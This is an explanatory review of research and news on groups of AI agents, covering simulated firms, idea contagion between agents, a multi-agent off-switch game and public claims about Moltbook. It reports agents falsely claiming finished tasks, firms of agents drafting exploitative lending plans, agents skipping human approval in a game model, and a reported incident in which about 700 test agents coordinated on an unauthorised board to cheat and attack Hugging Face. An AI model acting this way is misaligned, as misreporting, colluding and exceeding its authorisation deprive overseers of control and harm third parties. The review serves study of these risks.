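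A single long run can prove that something is possible and suggest what to test next, and its logs often show step by step how it happened. But one run can't establish how often it happens, and the model's effect can rarely be separated from the effects of the roles, the goals and the people involved. Emergence World comes closest to an experiment, though its setting is the most artificial. The AI Village is much more like real work, but almost everything about it changes over time.

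False reports appear in all three runs, and findings that recur in such different settings deserve more weight than any single run. Agents said they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not, wrote memories that were more certain than the facts supported, and claimed to have no credits when the records showed otherwise. The causes may differ, but in each case the error was discovered only when someone compared what the agent said with an independent record.

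None of these projects shows what agents would do without any human direction. Village agents got goals and occasional corrections from people, the six assistants mostly waited for instructions, and the simulated criminals had a prompt that rewarded aggression.

The third recurring problem is routine upkeep. A Village agent may forget an account it has been using, and one of the assistants repeatedly answered the same emails. In the rebuilt town, agents kept working but stopped recharging, and died with unspent credits. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found the same pattern in the original town's logs. They dealt with it by having the software automatically recharge any agent that ran out of energy but could still pay.

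## Can a group of agents behave worse than its members would alone?

Developers mostly train and test agents one at a time, but a group can lack a property that every member has. Agents that are each honest, refuse harmful requests and let people correct them may not behave that way as a group. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), an essay by Ben Bariach and Harry Law, argues that a collection of aligned agents, meaning agents that act as people intend, need not be aligned collectively.

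A group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone when they divide work so that none of them sees the whole. Anderson cites a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

Agents can also copy one another. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it".

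Finally, copies of one model have the same flaws. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations. Among 1,000 agents in unrelated situations, about ten will misbehave. If all 1,000 are in the same situation, usually none will, but one time in 100 they may all misbehave. Each agent would have done the same alone, so the group is no worse than its members, but the failure is much larger.

### Simulated firms

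In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with simulated firms on 12 tasks. In ten, a consultancy writes a business plan for a client. Its agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they email each other before one writes the plan. In the other two, a project manager and several coders build either a news recommender or a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

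In every task, increasing profit or cutting costs conflicts with avoiding harm. The consultancy requests resemble cases in which US agencies acted against companies. In one request, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and minorities who often refinance or pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans. A firm of agents proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000, and added paperwork to defend the practice to regulators. On scales from 1 to 7, the single agent scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, and the firm scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

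Seven language models graded the plans for ethics, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than firms on average. Part of this gap came from refusals, which get a perfect ethics score, but it was still 2.27 points without them. The single agents were also given the list of roles and told to simulate a discussion, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

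People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing who had written them also found a gap between single agents and firms. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and firms 0.38, while the language models used as graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The language models' scores probably exaggerated the gap somewhat.

Shen and colleagues also call the firms more effective, but this partly repeats the earlier finding. The researchers chose tasks in which the harmful option pays better, so a plan that avoids the harm will usually score lower on business.

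The gap nearly disappeared on some tasks with the next model. The table shows how much lower firms scored than single agents on ethics and how much higher they scored on business, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |
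| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |

On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, single agents scored about the same with either model, so the improvement with Opus 4.5 was specific to groups. On the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, which left the gap between them unchanged.

Results for the other models were mixed. Shen and colleagues also report a gap for Claude Sonnet 4, though in their appendix they describe it mainly for runs in which they instructed agents to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in firms. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so their firms hardly functioned. Testing Opus 4.1 only on its own would have given a wrong picture of how it behaved in a firm, but all five models date from 2025, and the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

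The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, just did them. When an agent objected or refused, its colleagues often stopped emailing it, so the final plan drew on the work of those that had cooperated. The firm's structure made little difference across 90 variants with 3 to 16 agents, and adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

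In one run of the news task, the harm may have been an accident. One agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation. Another wrote the code that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

This puts the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Views don't appear in the formula, so the second agent probably wasn't sacrificing accuracy to get clicks. A misunderstanding could explain the ranking, which would make sense as a list of articles for a fact-checker. A single agent would have been more likely to notice the contradiction, because it would have written both the documentation and the code.

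### Ideas that spread through a team

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents adopt ideas from one another and pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers instructed one of them to promote an idea by message. The ideas ranged from whale welfare to the supremacy of AI over people. A language model had rewritten each instruction over several rounds to make the idea spread better. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

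Harmless ideas spread widely. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents left their coding work to plan a system for translating whale sounds. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one colleague, ideas rarely reached the rest of the team.

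In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in their files. If agents carrying an idea pass it on in a share p of their meetings, it will tend to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured p for messages that asked agents to do something, such as create a file advertising a cryptocurrency. Agents that had copied the message into the file that defines their identity passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for it to spread. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need about six.

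Beliefs often changed along the way. After several meetings, a message about American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the Linux system the agents ran on.

The best defence was a paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas. It stopped nearly all transmission, even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. General ability offered less protection. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the messages containing requests for action, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

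In a local copy of Moltbook, messages spread only with the help of conventional malware. On the real platform, the researchers found attempts to spread such messages but no major success. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

The warning probably worked so well because it described exactly what the agents were about to face. General reminders may be less effective. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents in three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and that repeating their original instructions often made it worse. Timing also matters, because in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a belief was harder to remove from a group than to keep out.

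Agents with coding tasks also spread messages less, mainly because the work distracted them. But a task can only distract an agent from ideas unrelated to the task. If an idea is a shortcut to finishing the work, the task gives the agent a reason to adopt it. The spread of messages about whale welfare is therefore a poor guide to how cheating might spread.

### A preference hidden in a number

A warning or a message filter may not help if the messages look meaningless. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chain of six agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The researchers told the first agent to love a number, such as 613, and to spread that love. In this model, 613 makes "lion" a more likely answer to a question about its favourite animal. The researchers found such numbers by trying all 1,000 three-digit combinations.

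The agents then talked about the number, each passing a message to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal and asked every agent for its favourite animal.

With the ten numbers most strongly linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model normally does, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. But conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, and compared with those, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. The sixth agent showed a significant effect for only three of ten animals.

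The choice of number had little effect on honesty. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers linked to true answers with numbers linked to common misconceptions. The third agent got 74.2% of questions right with the numbers linked to true answers and 73.8% with the others, a difference of about three questions out of 684. The model scored 78.7% without the conversation, so talking about numbers lowered the score far more than the choice of number did.

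This would be a weak attack, but it would be hard to catch because someone reading the messages would see only agents discussing a number. The link between a number and an animal differs from model to model, so a different model could pass on the number without picking up the preference. A team made up of copies of one model is therefore more exposed than a team of different models.

### Two agents that would each ask permission

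Agents can also become harder to control without copying anyone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this in a model of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The agent can act, ask a human for approval or switch itself off, and it is corrigible if asking is at least as good for it as either of the other options.

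The agent doesn't know how valuable its action is, but it has an estimate with an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The human knows the true value but sometimes makes the wrong choice, and b measures how error-prone the human is. The agent asks only if:

size of m ≤ s² / (2b)

So an agent asks when it is unsure and the human is reliable. If s and b are both 1, it asks as long as m is between −0.5 and 0.5.

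Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Each would ask if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, of which the first gets 40% and the second 60%. The table shows what each agent expects, with Agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 cancels |
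|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 asks, Agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by asking (0.39). Once Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Agent 1 ends up with −0.10 and Agent 2 with 0.10, though each expected about 0.4 if both asked. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the agent that asks expects to lose money.

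0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, so these agents barely preferred to ask in the first place. But the failure doesn't depend on their being so close to the limit. With the same budget split, the formula implies that launching together is stable whenever each agent values its own campaign at some amount above 0.3 and the other's at minus that amount.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler example. They imagine two countries whose cyber-defence systems would each wait for a human if they were alone. Each system gets 6 points if both wait and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so each may act just because it expects the other to.

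The problem disappears when the values of the agents' actions add up. In that case, agents that would each ask when alone will also ask as a group, however many there are. The model assumes that agents choose simultaneously without communicating, and agents that could talk might agree to wait. The result is a proof about idealised agents, so we can't infer from it how often language models would behave this way.

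### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to work independently, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident.

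Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves. One agent created the board and, as its computing budget ran low, handed its work to a successor with more resources, which assigned jobs to the others. The group developed its own management rules, and agents began to call it a "swarm". They also used methods that others had shared, so some probably did things they couldn't have done alone.

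The agents mostly discussed tasks that seemed impossible. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, no model had solved 198 of the test's 989 tasks before the incident. These were 20% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One of the models had also cheated successfully in earlier training, which reinforced the behavior. Many agents thus faced the same kind of obstacle with similar habits, and some would probably have tried to cheat even without the board.

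That makes it hard to say how much worse the group made its members. Comparing the small minority of agents that used the board with the rest would be unfair because, as Anderson argues, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The other agents' behaviour may then have given it a justification for what it was already inclined to do. This could also explain why, when Anderson wrote in August, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

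OpenAI's later message-board test is better evidence that contact itself affects behavior, because GPT-5.6 Sol often followed instructions on the board that were unrelated to its task. Answering the question directly would require rerunning the original tasks with and without a shared board.

OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for the July test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. But weaker refusals can't fully explain why agents that were supposed to work alone recruited one another.

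OpenAI believes part of the explanation is that it trains models to work as subagents. A model that has learned to accept jobs from an orchestrator may also accept them from a stranger on a message board, which would fit how the successor agent handed out work. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. Agents could still work in teams if they can tell which channels are approved.

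Anderson expects rogue groups to become more ambitious over time, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to seek help. This incident offers only limited support for that idea, since the agents kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

The UK AI Security Institute reported something similar in August. According to Anderson, Mythos 5 agents in separate cybersecurity test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI incident. These agents, too, may already have been misbehaving when they made contact.

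The report shows that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic probably trains its models as subagents too, but Anderson could not confirm this. If subagent training is the main cause, developers can change that training. Anderson would be more worried if models had learned from general training that recruiting other agents is a good way to reach a goal. Developers could test whether subagent training is the cause by training two versions of a model, one with subagent tasks and one without, and comparing how often each seeks out other agents when it gets stuck.

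## How well do public and expert claims match the data?

Most people hear about interacting agents from headlines and well-known commentators, not from experiments. Seven questions are enough to check most of their claims:

1. Who or what produced the behaviour: the model, its harness, its owner, or a person posing as an agent?
2. What did the instructions invite the agents to do?
3. What did anyone compare the result with?
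4. What did it cost, in tokens or money?
5. How many runs were there?
6. Which model was it, and when?
7. Does the word used, such as "society", "religion" or "collusion", fit what someone measured?

A claim can fail on one question and still be partly right.

### Musk: "the very early stages of the singularity"

On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook opened, Elon Musk wrote on X that it was "just the very early stages of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and starts improving itself (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Musk added that humanity uses "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun", which was already true before Moltbook existed.

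The claim fails on the last question because the posts, replies and keywords that researchers have counted on Moltbook don't measure intelligence or self-improvement. Three days was also too short to show a lasting trend, and weekly activity has since fallen by more than 90%. AI did become far more capable in 2026, but the Navier–Stokes proof is much better evidence of that than anything on the forum.

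Some journalists also reported what agents wrote as if the agents had done it. Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, ran under a headline in which agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". The story's first paragraph warned that some people appeared to be posing as AI. Even a real agent's post about religion or overthrowing people shows only that the agent wrote it.

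### Karpathy's two posts

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" is the moment when AI starts to improve very quickly. He attached screenshots of a post that asked for private spaces where humans couldn't read what agents wrote. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots were fake. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review traced the post to a human pretending to be a bot.

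Late on 30 January, the day before Musk's remark, Karpathy published a longer post calling the site a "dumpster fire" and "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". He withdrew only part of the claim, although Fortune (2026) describes the post as backtracking. He still maintained that a network of this size was unprecedented and that its effects would be hard to predict.

The evidence supports the second post much better. Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, which confirmed the security warning. Karpathy also suggested that text might spread between agents like a virus. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found attempts at this on Moltbook, but no major success.

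The size of the network is harder to check. In *The first comprehensive audience analysis of Moltbook*, the audience-research company StatSocial found only 17,269 agents with any visible activity over eight days, and a third of those agents had never posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues counted about 124,000 active agents in the busiest week, so StatSocial probably saw only part of the forum. If the larger count is right, Moltbook was indeed the biggest network of its kind.

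### "AI theater"

MIT Technology Review came to the opposite conclusion from Musk and called Moltbook "AI theater". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes the magazine's argument that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". The magazine also quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

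The verdict is right about several of the famous posts, which people had staged. Greyling's statement is too broad, because once someone has set an agent up, a schedule can prompt it without its owner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a copy of Claude to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others on the site. One agent can't show how many comments were written this way, but it shows that people didn't need to write them.

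Alexander expected owners to range from those who let the agent post about anything to those who supplied the exact text. Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) quotes a similar view from the commentator Aakash Gupta, who wrote that human oversight had "moved up one level", from each message to the connection.

MIT Technology Review also wrote that agents do nothing they haven't been prompted to do. In one sense no observation could refute this, because a language model only ever responds to text. If it means that someone must have asked for the behaviour, later evidence counts against it as a general rule. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone in the July 2026 test, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, agents proposed truces and contests that nobody had suggested to them. Neither case happened on Moltbook, so they don't change the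 verdict on the forum's famous posts, but it would be a mistake to conclude from Moltbook that agents coordinate only when people tell them to.

The 1.5 million exposed access keys were a real danger to the agents' owners, whoever had written the posts, so the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 went too far when it said that "everything about Moltbook is hype".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a follow-up written after the site's first weekend, Alexander proposed asking whether a post has real causes and effects, which is a more useful test. For example, if an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, the test is whether it has such a job. Alexander had already checked one story this way. An agent called Emma described an experience from the previous year, and an eight-month-old Reddit post by its owner matched the story and used the same name for the assistant. This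 supports the story, but the owner may still have suggested posting it.

### "More agents is all you need"

The basic method in "More Agents Is All You Need" (2024) is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The "agents" had no tools and didn't need to talk to each other, so many researchers would now call them samples.

The paper's narrower claim is sound. In one of the studies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, a majority vote was clearly more accurate than a single answer. But the paper's title is wrong about teams that divide up a task. In the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, team scores ranged from 81% above a single agent's to 70% below.

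The Decoder, a German AI news site, contrasted that study with the slogan in *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. The headline is accurate, but some of the article's details mislead in the other direction. The article presents the study's 17-fold figure as the speed at which errors compound, although the figure is an estimate of extra work, and it bases firm advice for developers on the uncertain 45% threshold.

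The article reports that single agents completed 67 tasks per 1,000 tokens, compared with 21 for teams with an orchestrator. The single-agent figure can't be right, because it would mean each task took about 15 tokens, roughly one short sentence, while the trials in the study averaged about 4,800 tokens. The unit is probably wrong, though single agents may well have been about three times as efficient as the teams.

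### "Coding agents cannot be your teammates yet"

Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of coding agents succeed much less often than one agent that does both jobs, and they subtitled their January 2026 paper on CooperBench *Why Coding Agents Cannot be Your Teammates Yet*. They had no human comparison at first, but added one in the version for an October conference. Pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3. Although the comparison covers only ten tasks, chance would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. Dividing the work is therefore not the main obstacle. Even when each agent could complete its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

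This is strong evidence about the models tested, the best of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. But "cannot" is too strong for agents in general. In February 2026, weeks after the paper appeared, Anthropic reported that 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents had written a C compiler. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for about $20,000, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

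By Anthropic's own account, the agents worked well in parallel on one part of the project and badly on another. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test, so the work was easy to divide. Then they tried to compile Linux, which is one huge task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Without a single agent's results for comparison, it isn't clear how much the team gained overall.

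Du and colleagues' Relic also raised pairs of Opus 4.6 agents to the level of a single agent by having the harness enforce rules. The claim is right about ordinary pairs of the models tested, but only if it includes the word "yet".

In June 2026, Stanford's AI institute published a summary called *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, in which one of the researchers says that "today's best coding agents" lose nearly half their capability when paired up. By then, Anthropic alone had released three newer versions of Opus. The figures may also confuse readers, because Khatua and colleagues give an average loss of 30% in the abstract and a loss of about 50% for the leading models in the main text. The success rates in their appendix imply an average loss of about 43% across the five models.

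### A forecast that agents would be trained to work together

In August 2025, most teams of agents relied on prompts that spelled out each agent's role. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), the research group Epoch AI predicted that within one to two years this approach would fade and developers would train models to divide up work and coordinate by themselves.

Epoch AI's main reason was that working in parallel improves results and saves time. It cited Anthropic's research product, in which a team scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test. It also disclosed that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison wasn't at equal cost. It named two possible obstacles that have since proved important: the expense of running teams, and tasks that can't be split without a lot of shared context.

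Epoch AI's central prediction came true in a narrower form within about a year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it trains models to work as subagents. A subagent mostly learns to accept jobs and report back, while Epoch AI had described agents that also share ideas and settle conflicts among themselves.

In the clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, a page of rules still made a large difference to teams of 2026 models, so written instructions haven't yet faded in importance as Epoch AI predicted. It's too early to count this against the forecast, which runs until August 2027. Part of the forecast is also hard to score, because Epoch AI wrote only that it "wouldn't be surprised" by major announcements. Epoch AI also believed that most economically relevant tasks can be divided among agents, which nobody has established.

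OpenAI suspects that the same training also made its agents more willing to take jobs from strangers on a message board, a consequence missing from Epoch AI's forecast. The forecast was still right about the direction, and it is the most accurate of these claims apart from Karpathy's security warning.

### How one study changed on its way to the public

Li and colleagues' study of Moltbook shows how a careful result can become a sweeping one.

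| Version | Main message |
|---|---|
| Body of the paper | Moltbook "does not yet exhibit robust socialization" |
| Abstract | Scale and frequent interaction "alone are insufficient to induce socialization" |
| News article | Agents "never learn from each other" |
| News headline | "Just a massive void of bloated bot traffic" |

Li and colleagues describe one forum during its first twelve days, but in their abstract they conclude more generally that scale doesn't guarantee socialization. A single counterexample is enough to support that conclusion if the agents really were interacting. That is doubtful, since the agents' checklist didn't yet include reading replies to their own posts.

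The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. "Never" is a much stronger claim than twelve days of posts can support, and the month-long study by Feng and colleagues is also evidence against it. The claim about "bloated" traffic seems to come from a separate analysis by Zenity Labs, which the article mentions near the end. That analysis attributes the high comment counts to agents' automatic schedules.

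The article also reports a finding that doesn't fit its headline. Tokens resembling joke cryptocurrencies appeared across thousands of posts. The researchers took this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when they have an incentive, but owners promoting their own tokens could have produced the same pattern.

The article repeats at least one error from Li and colleagues. It opens with 2.6 million agents interacting "with zero human involvement", and Li and colleagues had written that there were no human users in the loop. Only about 39,000 accounts, or 1.5% of the 2.6 million, had written the posts and comments in the data.

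The two sceptical accounts of Moltbook also undermine each other. One is that people controlled the agents, but if people directed every post, the study reveals little about whether AI agents influence one another. People probably directed some of the activity but not all of it, which weakens both conclusions.

Headlines can also leave out the setup. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, the agents' contradictory instructions made a conflict almost certain. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage* includes this cause. TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* makes the conflict sound like the result of a character flaw, although the article explains that the researchers set it up deliberately. Neither headline indicates the large difference between models.

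### What outsiders can't check

The procedure often stops at the first question because the necessary records, such as the logs of Moltbook's agents, are private. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face incident, but everyone else has to rely on what OpenAI and those investigators chose to publish.

Anyone can check the Navier–Stokes proof, but only OpenAI could test whether the agents needed to message each other to find it. The test would require rerunning the search without messages, and the models are unreleased.

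Even a sound result can be out of date within months. Earlier in 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that agents coordinated badly with unfamiliar partners even in very simple games, and usually did worse when they wrote a program to play for them. On 30 November, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Their agents also wrote programs to play cooperative games, including the cooking game Overcooked V2. The researchers paired programs from separate runs, which had never practised together.

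In a kitchen game where partners have to agree on a convention during play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points, compared with 23 for the best earlier method in the comparison. In Yokai, a cooperative card game that depends on memory, Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small sample of 25 games.

Chirra and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the games. GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six kitchens but still beat every earlier method. That makes memorisation less likely, though a model could have learned useful strategies without learning the names.

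Besides using newer models, the later tests let agents run their program against copies of itself and revise it, whereas Hayler and colleagues' agents had to write theirs in one go. Better models seem to be part of the explanation, because in the same setup GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 on one version of Yokai and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.7. Most of these scores also come from pairing programs written by the same model, which is easier than meeting a real stranger, although Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different models worked together too. Hayler and colleagues' result may still be correct for GPT-5.2 writing code in a single attempt, but it no longer supports a general claim that agents can't coordinate with partners they haven't met.
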